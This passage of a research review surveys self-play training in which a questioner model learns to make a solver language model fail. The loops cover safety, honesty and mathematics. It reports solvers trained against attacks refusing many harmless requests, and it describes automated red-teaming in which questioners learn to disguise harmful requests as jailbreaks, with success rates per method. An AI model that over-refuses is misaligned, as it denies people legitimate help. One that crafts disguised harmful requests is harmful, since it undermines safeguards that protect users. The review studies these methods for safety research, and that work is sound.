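In the last pair of rows, novelty fell from 35.4 to 2.4 as the failure rate rose eighteenfold. The questioner had apparently moved back towards familiar requests. It had not settled on a single request, since similarity within a batch, the experiment's other measure, did not rise. Llama-2-7b-chat is much harder to make fail than Vicuna, and when successes are rare, each one has a large influence on the next round. An earlier method that trains the questioner by reinforcement learning, with an added reward for variety, reached a failure rate of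 4.2% on this pair and kept novelty at 33.7.

Some of the failures are also mild. Li and colleagues' examples against Llama-2-7b-chat include a request for lower-risk investment ideas and another for help finding a former colleague. The solver answers both cautiously, but the classifier labels the answers unsafe. A questioner trained on these labels learns to elicit answers that the classifier flags, including some that wouldn't worry a person.

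For stage 4, the researchers paired each successful request with Vicuna's own answer under an instruction to respond safely, or with a stock refusal where it still failed. They mixed in an equal amount of ordinary helpful data and fine-tuned Vicuna on the result. They then measured its unsafe answers on held-out HH-RLHF requests and on two outside test sets:

| Vicuna's training data | HH-RLHF | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
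|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 5.36% | 3.46% | 24% |
| 3B questioner, warm-up only | 1.41% | 1.15% | 4% |
| 3B questioner, trained on failures | 2.16% | 0.38% | 0% |
| 7B questioner, warm-up only | 2.07% | 0.77% | 6% |
| 7B questioner, trained on failures | 1.60% | 0.38% | 0% |

Most of the improvement comes from the warm-up alone. Training the questioner on failures as well helped on both outside sets, but with the smaller questioner it did worse than the warm-up alone on HH-RLHF, by eight requests out of 1,063. The novelty scores show that the 3B questioner moved furthest from its HH-RLHF seeds against Vicuna. A questioner that only imitates those seeds may give better practice for a test drawn from the same source, which would explain the worse result on HH-RLHF.

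The trained questioners may have won on the outside sets because they supplied more data, regardless of the quality of each request. Li and colleagues gave each method 10,000 prompts and kept the requests that drew unsafe answers. The trained questioners yielded 2,994 and 8,890 such requests. At failure rates of 5% to 7%, the warm-up versions would have yielded only several hundred.

### Honesty and mathematics: small gains at equal size

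The other two experiments do control for the amount of data. The goal of the honesty experiment is to make the solver's confidence match how often it is right. Here the solver fails when its answers to a question are inconsistent, whether or not they are wrong. Vicuna answers each multiple-choice question ten times, and the more its answers vary, the higher the question's uncertainty score. The seeds are 2,448 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A generated question counts as uncertain if it scores above the median for those seeds.

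Only 14.3% of the warm-up questioner's questions passed that threshold, and one round of preference training raised the share to 23.8%. Half of the MMLU questions pass it by definition, so even the trained questioner's questions were easier than the human-written ones it imitated.

Vicuna was then trained on the questions and their answers, with the words "I am unsure" added wherever its uncertainty was high. The main measure is average precision, which ranks the solver's answers from most to least confident, calculates the share of correct answers at each point down the list, and averages those shares. A solver scores close to 1 if it is wrong only when its confidence is low.

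| Training data | Questions | Average precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU questions | 2,448 | 0.701 | 48.2% |
| Warm-up only | 2,448 | 0.685 | 44.5% |
| Trained on failures | 2,448 | 0.703 | 44.9% |
| Warm-up only | 10,000 | 0.729 | 46.8% |
| Trained on failures | 10,000 | 0.763 | 48.0% |

This is ReverseGen's best evidence, since the trained questioner did better at both data sizes on both measures. But quadrupling the data helped more than training the questioner. It added 0.044 to average precision without failure training and 0.060 with it, whereas failure training added 0.018 at the smaller size and 0.034 at the larger. One of the printed examples shows how a questioner can easily produce uncertainty by offering only wrong answers. It asks for the composition of two cubic functions, which has degree nine, and offers four cubic answers. The question is answerable only because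 the researchers had added "None" as a fifth option.

In mathematics, Llama-3-8B wrote questions for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and every method supplied 7,903 training examples. Before training, the solver scored 79.89% on GSM8K and 58.78% on GSM-Plus. Training on the warm-up questioner's data raised these scores to 81.44% and 59.00%, while training on the preference-trained questioner's data raised them to 80.93% and 59.31%. Preference training the questioner thus lowered the solver's GSM8K score by about seven questions out of 1,319 and raised its GSM-Plus score by 0.31 points. Li and colleagues suggest that current benchmarks may miss the benefit, or that difficult questions need a better training method.

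Another possible explanation is that the warm-up questioner was already imitating questions the solver had failed, because the team had saved time by choosing only those questions as seeds. The comparison therefore measures what preference training adds when the seeds are hard, which in mathematics was almost nothing.

### When no answer is simply wrong

A solver's essay or travel plan can be poor without being wrong. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, August 2026) therefore scores answers instead of marking them right or wrong. A third model, the *judge*, reads a task and an answer and gives a number between 0 and 1. The questioner's reward for a task is 1 minus the average score of the solver's answers, so the reward is highest for tasks that the solver answers badly.

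That reward alone would favour repeating one hard task or writing something unreadable. J-Zero therefore groups near-identical tasks in a batch and subtracts a penalty proportional to the group's size. Suppose the solver's answers to a task score 0.3 on average and a quarter of the batch is close copies of that task. With the penalty at full weight, the reward is 1 − 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.45. The reward for a well-formed task never falls below zero. A task that lacks the required markup gets −1, minus any repetition penalty. The questioner trains on these rewards with GRPO, which treats the whole batch of tasks as one group.

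Unlike ReverseGen, J-Zero then has the updated questioner write a larger pool of tasks and trains the solver on those where the judge's scores for different answers vary most. A task on which every answer scores 0.1 earns the questioner a high reward but gives the solver no training signal. R-Zero and Absolute Zero, a similar loop for programming tasks, build this preference for mixed results into the questioner's reward, which favours tasks that the solver fails only some of the time.

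The judge also trains in every round, because a fixed judge stops telling good answers from better ones once the solver reaches its level. Its training pairs come from within the loop, and their labels do not depend on the judge's own scores:

- The solver's answer counts as better than the questioner's answer to the same task, since only the solver trains to answer.
- An answer assembled from the solver's solutions to three to five subtasks counts as better than the solver's answer in one go.

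Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions with an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8. Its judgments matched the first kind of label in 88% of cases at the start and about 66% later, as the tasks became too hard for both models. Most labels of the second kind were backwards in the first round, when the assembled answer was better in only 21% of cases. Most were correct from the fourth round, and the share later reached 70% to 80%.

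The results with Qwen3-4B-Base as questioner and solver are averages over benchmarks with checkable answers and over open-ended benchmarks, which other AI models graded:

| Method | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero, fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

J-Zero was still improving after ten rounds, while R-Zero peaked after two. J-Zero's gains over the untrained model were similar with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, at 7.9 and 10.2 points. They were much smaller with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which rose from 44.1 to 46.0 on checkable tasks and from 17.0 to 17.3 on open-ended ones. Unlike the Qwen models, the Llama model had already been instruction-tuned, so part of the Qwen gain may come from learning to respond like an assistant.

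Two features of the experiment make the method look better than it is. The judge starts as a finished reward model, trained on a large collection of preferences, so the claim that the loop needs no data applies only to the questioner and solver. The researchers also stopped training with each method, including the rivals, just before its benchmark average began to fall, so they chose the final models partly by their test scores.

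The ablations concern the judge and don't show how much the questioner's training contributes. DiagEvo's results suggest that it can matter a lot.

### Safety training as a contest

ReverseGen trains its questioner against a fixed solver. Several safety projects update both, so the questioner adapts to each new solver. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) is an early example from Meta. Its questioner and solver both started as the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model after ordinary instruction training, with about 1,700 harmful requests as seeds.

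In each MART round, the questioner sees a hostile request that succeeded earlier and writes a similar one. The solver answers, and two reward models score the answer for safety and helpfulness. If the safety score is low, the new request joins the questioner's training data, paired with the older request that prompted it. If both scores are high, the answer joins the solver's training data. The solver's failures therefore train mainly the questioner. The helpfulness score is meant to filter out blunt refusals, such as one that scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness.

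The safety reward model counted these shares of unsafe answers:

| Test requests | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out requests like the seeds | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's harmlessness set | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The questioner's newest requests | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

The questioner kept up with the solver for two rounds and then fell behind. By the fourth round, only a tenth of its requests succeeded, too few to produce enough training data, so Ge and colleagues stopped there. They also tried an untrained questioner that was given examples in its prompt. It found the fewest failures of all the methods they compared and improved the solver least.

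Human reviewers found that unsafe answers to the held-out requests fell from 17.2% to 8.0%, a drop of 54%, while the reward model measured a drop of 85%. The same reward model had selected the training data, and a solver trained on data it selected will tend to get high scores from it. Helpfulness scores fell by 3% to 4% between the first and fourth rounds on the team's own questions and barely changed on an outside set.

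### From rounds to continuous self-play

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) removed the separate rounds. In its system, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both roles and learns from both continuously. Half of the seed requests are harmful and half are harmless. As questioner, the model rewrites a seed to disguise a harmful request or to make a harmless one look suspicious, and then it answers the rewritten request as solver. A classifier decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.

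The solver earns one reward for giving a safe answer and another for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one. It loses reward for doing the opposite in either case. The questioner's main reward is the reverse of the solver's, so it can gain reward by getting the solver to refuse a harmless request. If harmless requests were left out, the solver's easiest strategy would be to refuse everything.

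Liu and colleagues prove that if the contest reaches an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the solver's answers are safe according to the judge. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero, which gives the solver a safe reply to any request. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, object that an ordinary equilibrium guarantees safety only on average over the requests the questioner actually makes. They use a stricter equilibrium in which the solver must respond as well as possible to every conceivable request. Their proof also assumes that a safe refusal is always available, so neither theorem by itself rules out a solver that refuses too much. They add a reward term to address excessive refusal. They also alternate between training two separate models because they expect opposing goals to conflict within one.

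*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) also uses separate models for the questioner and solver, but changes the questioner's goal. If the questioner's reward is the reverse of the solver's, it can win by getting the solver to produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a useful answer. The paper's system, AdvGame, rewards the questioner only when the solver gives a well-formed answer of the wrong kind, either complying with a harmful request or politely deflecting a harmless one. The questioner then has to make the solver mistake one kind of request for the other. The judge compares two answers at a time instead of scoring each on its own.

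Training the questioner made the solver safer in tests by Paulus and colleagues, but other choices mattered more. They compared a fully trained questioner with one that learned only to use the correct format. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, the solver gave harmful answers to 8.5% of requests after training with the full questioner and 16.6% after training with the format-only one. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the two were almost level, at 4.7% and 5.1%. Scoring answers one at a time raised the WildJailbreak figure to 30.8%, and generating text with the latest weights instead of a running average of recent ones raised it to 49.5%.

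Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison with Qwen2.5-14B. A solver trained on a fixed set of attacks gave harmful answers to 50.5% of the WildJailbreak requests, while one trained by self-play did so for 37.2%. The self-play solver complied with slightly fewer harmless requests, 96.9% compared with 98.8%.

A questioner can also be too weak to be useful. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Attack and Defend* that when both models start untrained, the solver soon defeats nearly every attack, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. The solver's rewards then hardly vary. Their system, AdvGRPO, therefore trains the questioner alone first. Skipping that step raised the rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak from 21.8% to 32.1%, averaged over three runs, but the runs without it differed so much that the size of the effect is uncertain.

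A solver may also learn to resist only the questioner it trained with. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw their questioner settle on a few kinds of attack, and they suspect that this left the solver weak against unfamiliar ones. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a larger effort to train one questioner against varied solvers. It reports that self-play made solvers outside the training more robust and scaled better than prompting a fixed questioner, even one that could test and refine its attacks. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) instead has the model revisit past attempts that earned low rewards, so that it does not train only on its latest failures.

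### The cost in refused harmless requests

A solver that trains on hostile requests can learn to refuse anything that resembles one. Two test sets measure this *over-refusal*. WildJailbreak includes harmless requests written in the style of its attacks, and XSTest contains harmless requests that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a process on a Linux computer. The table gives results before and after training.

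| System and solver | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 94.8% → 96.0% |
| Self-RedTeam, Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | 92.4% → 94.9% |
| Self-RedTeam, Llama-3.1-8B with safety training removed | 99.1% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 80.6% | 98.8% → 92.0% |
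| AdvGame, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% → 8.5% | 100% → 94.4% | 82.4% → 81.2% |
| AdvGame, Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6% → 6.4% | 98.8% → 69.9% | 84.4% → 88.0% |
| AdvGRPO, Qwen2.5-7B, 7B questioner | 85.9% → 31.7% | 99.2% → 95.6% | 95.6% → 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, Qwen2.5-7B, 14B questioner | 85.9% → 21.2% | 99.2% → 88.8% | 95.6% → 93.6% |

Every system gave fewer harmful answers but also answered fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless requests. The worst case is AdvGame with Llama, which went from refusing about one in 80 of these harmless requests to three in ten. The same model's score on XSTest rose, so that benchmark alone would not have revealed the problem. The rewards in all three systems penalise over-refusal, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. In AdvGRPO, the stronger questioner produced a solver that was safer but more likely to refuse.

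The rows can be compared within a system but not between systems. For instance, Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their solver answers 95.6% of the XSTest requests and that AdvGame's answers 81.2%, a figure they took from Paulus and colleagues. But the two teams also measured different scores for the same untrained Qwen model: 95.6% for Bullwinkel and colleagues and 82.4% for Paulus and colleagues. Nearly all of the difference between the solvers therefore comes from how the two teams measured, and neither system changed the score by much.

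Details of the training can matter more than the reward. In Self-RedTeam, the model writes out private reasoning before it acts in either role. Llama-3.1-8B answered 93.6% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests with this step and 52.8% without it. Paulus and colleagues trained a Llama model themselves using Self-RedTeam's public code, and it answered 72.8%, about the same as their own system's 69.9%.

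Self-play alone also cut Qwen2.5-14B's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, from 36.9 to 21.0, even though the model answered nearly all of the harmless requests. Liu and colleagues restored the score to 38.1 by mixing in ordinary questions and the original model's answers to them. This raised the share of harmful answers on WildJailbreak from 27.2% to 37.2%, which was still half of the original 74.2%.

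## Is the solver wrong, or is the question?

A question is *faulty* if it is invalid or has a wrong reference answer, and *sound* otherwise. A questioner trained to make the solver fail is rewarded as much for a faulty question as for a hard but sound one. Even an excellent solver is usually marked wrong on a faulty question, because a sensible answer doesn't match the reference. A filter that keeps only the questions marked wrong therefore keeps nearly all the faulty ones and discards most of the sound ones.

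### How the filter concentrates faults

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reasoning from an observation back to its probable cause, shows how large the effect is. Suppose a questioner writes 10,000 questions, and 500 of them (5%) have a wrong reference answer. The solver gets 90% of the sound questions right. On the faulty ones, the loop marks it wrong 95% of the time, since it occasionally makes the same mistake as the reference. The filter then keeps 950 of the 9,500 sound questions and 475 of the 500 faulty ones, so a third of the kept questions are faulty. In general:

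faulty share of kept questions = f × m / (f × m + (1 − f) × (1 − a))

Here f is the share of all questions that are faulty, m is the share of faulty questions on which the loop marks the solver wrong, and a is the solver's accuracy on sound questions. If the solver improves and the questions stay the same, the real failures dwindle but the faulty questions remain:

| Accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Faulty share |
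|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 475 | 9% |
| 90% | 950 | 475 | 33% |
| 95% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 98% | 190 | 475 | 71% |
| 99% | 95 | 475 | 83% |

So as the solver improves, a larger share of the questions that pass the filter are faulty. As a rule of thumb, half of the kept questions are faulty once the solver's error rate on sound questions falls to the rate at which the questioner writes faulty ones. To keep the faulty share at 10% with a solver that is 98% accurate, the questioner could write only about one faulty question in 430.

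A questioner that writes harder questions as the solver improves can keep the solver's accuracy at 90% and the faulty share at a third. But harder questions are probably harder to write correctly, so a larger fraction of them may be faulty.

Real loops show the same effect, as in the many rejected errors in Adversarial NLI and R-Zero's self-consistency filter. *Questioning the Questions* (Li et al.) found that 39.5% of R-Zero's fifth-round questions were valid before filtering and 27.6% afterwards. An invalid question was therefore about 1.7 times as likely to pass the filter as a valid one.

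### Five reasons for a wrong mark

A loop can mark an answer wrong for any of these reasons:

- Gap in skill: the solver doesn't know a fact or can't carry out a method.
- Wrong reference answer: the solver may be right.
- Invalid question: the question is ambiguous or impossible to answer.
- Marking error: the answer is right but the marker doesn't recognise it, for instance because the solver wrote 1/12 and the reference is 0.08333.
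- Chance: the solver usually gets the question right but slipped this time.

Invalid questions can look normal. *A ChatGPT-based approach for questions generation in higher education* (2025) gives an example written by ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of the chatbot. The exercise gives a company's annual demand for a product, its price and the cost of storing it, then asks for the best order size. It can't be solved because it omits the cost of placing an order. Of 60 calculation exercises, 28% lacked necessary data, compared with about 4% of the multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Newer models presumably do better, but the difference between question types matters because many of these loops generate calculation exercises.

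Giving the solver ten attempts at each question helps with some of these causes:

| Reason | Likely pattern in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Chance | Most answers are right |
| Gap in skill | Few or no answers are right; the wrong ones may agree or scatter |
| Wrong reference answer | A good solver's answers agree with each other but not with the reference |
| Invalid question | Answers scatter, or agree on an assumption the question never states |
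| Marking error | The marker rejects every answer written in the same form |

Of the possible causes of a wrong answer, only chance produces a distinctive pattern when the solver answers the same question repeatedly. If ten answers agree with each other but not with the reference, the reference may be wrong or the solver may have a firm misconception. If the answers scatter, the question may be too hard or may have no answer. Distinguishing between the two causes in each case requires examining the question itself.

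Requiring repeated failure can raise the share of faulty questions. Suppose that half of the 950 sound questions in the worked case are real gaps and half are slips, and that the solver fails the real gaps and the 475 faulty questions every time. A filter that requires four wrong answers out of four removes almost all of the slips. That leaves 475 real gaps and 475 faulty questions, so the faulty share rises from a third to about half.

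### People, stronger models and programs

The filter multiplies the rate of faults, which depends on the quality of the reference answers. Human answers are the usual standard, but they contain mistakes too. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) cites label error rates of 1% to 5% for human-made datasets, so the 5% in the worked case is at the top of that range. Several loops instead rely on a stronger model, which costs less than people. Its error rate depends on the subject, though, and developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to use.

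Running a program gives an exact result. Absolute Zero works this way, according to *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025): a model proposes programming tasks, and a software environment validates each one and supplies the correct answer. Little can go wrong if the question asks what a program prints. But if the question describes a calculation in words, the program may correctly answer a slightly different question.

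### Information that only the questioner has

A questioner can also write questions it couldn't answer from memory if it has a source the solver can't see. AutoBencher uses this idea in a similar loop, though to build tests rather than training data. GPT-4 proposes topics, writes questions about them, sees how accurately another model answers, and uses this record to propose harder topics. While writing, GPT-4 can consult Wikipedia articles or, for mathematics, run Python code that computes the answer, but the model being tested has access to neither.

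A question can be unclear even when its source supports the stored answer. One AutoBencher question asks what happened to ammonoids, an extinct group of shelled sea animals, during the Permian-Triassic extinction. The stored answer is that they had suffered a selective pulse of extinction ten million years earlier. A solver could correctly reply that most of them died out and still fail to match the stored answer.

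*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trains one model as both questioner and solver. The questioner reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer comes from the passage. The solver sees only the question. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the average score over mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks was 43.9% with documents and 40.7% without them.

In one SPICE example, the passage gives the diameters of the Sun and Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The questioner invents a planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse, gives the moon's distance, and asks for the star's. The correct option is the Sun's real distance, which appears in the passage. But the quoted passage doesn't give the moon's distance, so the questioner apparently calculated it. If it had made an arithmetic mistake, the stored answer would still have appeared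 in the document but been wrong for the question.

SPICE rewards the questioner most for questions that the solver gets right half the time. When Liu and colleagues instead rewarded the questioner only when the solver failed, the final average fell from 44.9% to 40.7%. Faulty questions could explain the drop, but so could valid questions that were far too hard.

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema et al., 2026) extends the method to tasks with no single correct answer, such as summaries and plans. A frozen copy of the original model reads the source document, writes a *rubric* (a list of points that a good answer should cover), and grades the solver's answer against it. The solver doesn't receive the document and has to find the facts by searching.

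The quality of the rubric matters more than the size of the grader. When Kwan and colleagues varied the grader from 4 to 32 billion parameters, the average score on open-ended benchmarks stayed between 41.5 and 42.2. Using a 4-billion-parameter model instead of an 8-billion one to write the rubrics lowered the average by 2.8 points. The smaller model's rubrics often left out specific facts from the document, so any answer on the right topic could pass, even if it was wrong. A wrong reference answer has the opposite effect, because it causes correct answers to be marked as failures.

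The grader also tended to give longer answers higher scores, so SCOPE penalizes length. Without the penalty, Qwen3-8B's average fell from 37.7 before training to 32.8 after three rounds.

### A teacher that reads the document

In SPICE, the questioner supplies the answer. *DARC* (Fan, Ye and Lin, 2026) gets it from a *teacher*, which has the same weights as the solver but can read the document. The teacher answers each question eight times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. DARC drops the question if fewer than 30% of the answers agree, so three matching answers out of eight are enough to keep it.

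Reading the document helps less than one might expect. Fan and colleagues compared a model's answers with and without the document on questions where the two differed, and calculated how often the document led to the better result:

| Length of document | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 52.9% | 54.5% |
| Medium | 54.8% | 60.0% |
| Long | 39.2% | 48.7% |
| All lengths | 50.9% | 53.9% |

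For the smaller model, the document was barely better than chance overall and did harm when it was long. Fan and colleagues suggest that long documents contain too much irrelevant material. Replacing the teacher with an ordinary majority vote lowered the solver's average by 1.7 points in mathematics and 0.5 in general reasoning, so the teacher helps somewhat, though Fan and colleagues acknowledge that its labels remain noisy.

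The teacher also can't fix an ambiguous question. In one DARC question, based on a passage about monitoring network traffic, the solver has to choose the main reason to balance the load among routers. The stored answer is to measure traffic efficiently across the whole network. Two of the other options are to avoid monitoring the same traffic twice and to avoid missing any. Both problems are in the passage, and a solver that hasn't read it could reasonably choose either.

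### What a majority vote measures

A loop with no outside source of answers can use the solver's most common answer as the reference, as *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does. If the solver makes the same mistake in all ten attempts at a question, that mistake becomes the reference and the loop records a perfect score. A filter that keeps only the questions the solver gets wrong then discards this one, although it exposes the kind of gap the loop is meant to find. More attempts don't fix this, because the vote measures how much the solver's answers disagree, not whether they are wrong, and a larger sample only identifies the most common answer more precisely.

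Agreement is still useful evidence that a label is correct. In experiments with GPT-4.1-mini, *MILES* (2026) found that labels with high agreement were more accurate than the full set on every benchmark, although some confident errors remained. Removing those errors made no clear difference to the results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. But MILES builds a memory from individual steps of solutions, and a solution with a wrong final answer can contain good steps. A method that rewards the solver only for its final answer lacks this protection against wrong labels.

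Votes are also least reliable on the hard questions that a failure loop is meant to find. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports that a comparison method that did not improve its labels over rounds produced much less accurate pseudo-labels as the questions got harder.

### Measured error rates

Few of these systems report how often their reference answers are wrong. The AutoBencher figures come from paid workers who checked its answers, and the R-Zero figures come from Liu and colleagues.

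| Source of reference answers | Measured error rate |
|---|---|
| People | 1% to 5% in existing datasets |
| A program | 3% in AutoBencher's mathematics questions |
| A document only the questioner sees | AutoBencher: 3% in economics, 6.7% in history, 7.2% in science |
| A teacher that reads the document | No figure for DARC |
| The solver's majority answer | R-Zero: 21% at first, 37% after several rounds |

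These rates come from different questions and different checkers, so small differences mean little. The gap between R-Zero and the rest is large, although AutoBencher also had a much stronger questioner.

A source with slightly more wrong stored answers can still produce more trustworthy failures if its questions are harder. The best model failed 44% of AutoBencher's history questions. If it failed every question whose stored answer was wrong, those questions would make up about 15% of its failures. On the human-written history questions used for comparison, the best model failed 10.3%. If 5% of those questions had wrong stored answers, they would account for nearly half of its failures under the same assumption.

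### Checks before the filter

The filter raises the proportion of faulty questions, so most loops try to remove them first. The simplest check covers only format. In *V-Zero* (2026), which trains a model on questions about images, a question counts as valid if it has four options and the required markup. Only 64.9% of the untrained model's questions passed. SPICE's definition of a valid question is similar. A check like this catches broken output, but the exercise with the missing ordering cost would pass.

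Another option is to keep only questions that the model answers confidently. *Generate-Then-Validate* (2025) uses small language models to write multiple-choice questions for an environmental science course. Of 8,200 questions, 6,043 passed a format check. Requiring one answer to have a probability of at least 0.9 removed 43% of these, leaving 3,426, and a topic check left 3,205. The confidence check may suit a teacher, who needs questions with clear answers, but in a failure loop it removes hard questions as well as ambiguous ones and keeps questions on which the model is confidently wrong.

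A model can also judge the question directly. *RISE* (2026) warns that a questioner rewarded for difficulty may produce questions that seem hard but are meaningless. Its judge shares the solver's weights, on the reasoning that a model able to answer questions should also be able to assess them. The judge checks, among other things, that the question is well formed and answerable from the image. But when Li and colleagues told R-Zero's solvers to reject invalid questions, the solvers caught only 10% to 26% of them. Li and colleagues therefore train the solver to reject invalid questions in their own system, R-Quest.

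SCOPE's judge checks that a task names things the solver can look up and that it relates to the source document. Without these checks, the questioner drifted towards generic tasks that ignored the document, and Qwen3-8B averaged 37.4 after three rounds, compared with 43.1 for the full system. The checks don't cover the rubric, so a relevant task can still have a rubric that almost any answer satisfies.

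### When the checker is no stronger than the solver

A checker that can't solve a question has trouble telling whether the question is hard or faulty. If it rejects every question it can't confirm, it may remove the ones the solver would learn most from.

With the 98%-accurate solver, the filter kept 190 sound questions and 475 faulty ones, so 71% were faulty. A checker that catches 90% of the faulty questions leaves about 48 of them. If it also wrongly rejects a fifth of the sound questions, 152 remain and the faulty share falls to 24%. But questions that are hard for the solver may also be hard for the checker. If, as a result, it rejects four fifths of the sound questions, only 38 remain and more than half of the kept questions are still faulty.

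Checking doesn't always require the ability to solve, though. Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, use integration, the reverse of differentiation in calculus. Differentiating a formula is mechanical, while integrating one can take ingenuity. Their questioner can start from √x(eˣ − 1), differentiate it, and ask for the integral of (eˣ(2x + 1) − 1)/(2√x). A program differentiates the proposed answer and compares the result with the question. Their system, VHG, gives the questioner this reward:

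reward = 1 − pass rate, if the program accepts the question and answer; otherwise 0

The solver's failures therefore count only after the question has passed the validity check. In the first 50 training steps, the questioner mainly learned to write valid questions, and the valid share rose from 30.6% to 65.2%. It then learned to write harder ones. By step 200, 75.5% of its questions were valid, and the solver's pass rate on valid questions had fallen from 42.0% to 17.6%.

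VHG can also recognise valid questions that the solver gets wrong in all ten attempts. These made up 4.6% of the generated pool in the first round and 8.7% in the third. A majority vote can't identify them, because its reference answer has to be one of the solver's own. VHG stores these questions and retests them later, and they become eligible for training once the solver gets at least one attempt in ten right.

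With VHG, the solver's accuracy on a set of competition integrals rose from 28.8% to 51.0% after three rounds. R-Zero never exceeded 31.9%, and ordinary GRPO without generated questions reached 38.8%. The comparison doesn't control for computing time, but the gap between VHG and R-Zero is large.

Few subjects have such a convenient check. For general mathematics, Lai and colleagues used DeepSeek V3.2 to judge questions while training the questioner and GPT-5.4 to check the solver's training data. Both are much stronger than the 4-billion-parameter solver. The solver's overall accuracy rose from 56.8% to 69.0%, but ordinary GRPO reached 67.6%, so the generated questions added only 1.4 points.

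Extra information can also make the checker stronger than the solver. AutoBencher's low error rates suggest that this works well with a capable model and a reliable source, while DARC's results show that a small model may gain little from a long document. A checker can also sometimes find a fault without having the answer. To reject the order-size exercise, for example, it only has to detect that a cost is missing.

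## Should questions the solver always fails be kept?

When a solver fails all eight attempts at a valid question with a correct reference answer, whether to keep the question depends mainly on how the solver will train. Supervised fine-tuning can use the question if a trustworthy source supplies a full answer, but GRPO needs at least one successful attempt. Designers who use GRPO can drop the question or store it and retest it after later rounds, as VHG does with its unsolved integrals.

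### Learning from a written answer

Supervised fine-tuning makes a given solution more probable. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, give its loss as the average over the training examples of:

loss = −log P(reference solution, given the question)

Questions far beyond the solver produce the largest losses. The loss is 0.69 when the solver gives the reference solution a probability of one half, and 13.8 when the probability is one in a million. Training on such hard questions helped in LLM2LLM's experiments on GSM8K, where the solver failed nearly every seed question.

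The formula works the same way for a wrong reference solution. A good solver also assigns that solution a low probability, so the loss is large and training pushes the solver towards the mistake. Solutions can also be hard to obtain for the most capable models, since paying experts to write them doesn't scale, as Zhao and colleagues point out.

### Why GRPO needs at least one success

Suppose that, in GRPO, the solver makes G attempts at a question and gets k of them right, with a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The mean reward is m = k/G and the standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)). When the group contains both right and wrong answers, the advantages are:

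advantage of a right answer = √((1 − m) / m)

advantage of a wrong answer = −√(m / (1 − m))

If k is 0, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. Programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, as Huang and colleagues do in R-Zero, so every advantage is zero. Training multiplies each attempt's influence by its advantage, so eight wrong answers have no influence. A separate penalty still keeps the solver close to an earlier version of itself, but it doesn't depend on which answers are right. Eight right answers also have advantages of zero, so they have no influence either.

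The pass rate p determines how often this happens. A single attempt earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is p. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so the average squared reward is also p. The variance is the average squared reward minus the square of the average reward, or p − p² = p(1 − p). It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. The chance that a group of G attempts contains both right and wrong answers is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. The table also shows groups of 64, the size DeepSeekMath used.

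| Pass rate | Reward variance | Chance of a mixed group of 8 | Chance of a mixed group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 8% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 34% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 83% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 99% | over 99% |

Eight failed attempts don't show that the solver can't answer a question. A solver with a pass rate of 0.05 on a question fails all eight attempts two thirds of the time, and one with a pass rate of 0.3 does so 6% of the time. More attempts would identify some of the questions it can sometimes answer, but the solver has to generate another answer for each attempt.

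A hard question can be quite useful once the solver gets it right. A single right answer out of eight has an advantage of about 2.6, compared with 1 for each right answer in an evenly split group. The absolute values of all eight advantages add up to 5.3 in the first case and 8 in the second, so by this measure a group with one success provides two thirds as much signal as an evenly split one. The main drawback of hard questions is the number of groups with no success.

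### Rewarding questions that the solver sometimes fails

ReverseGen trains its questioner to prefer any question the solver fails. By contrast, several systems that train with GRPO give the questioner little or no reward for a question the solver never gets right, or appears never to get right.

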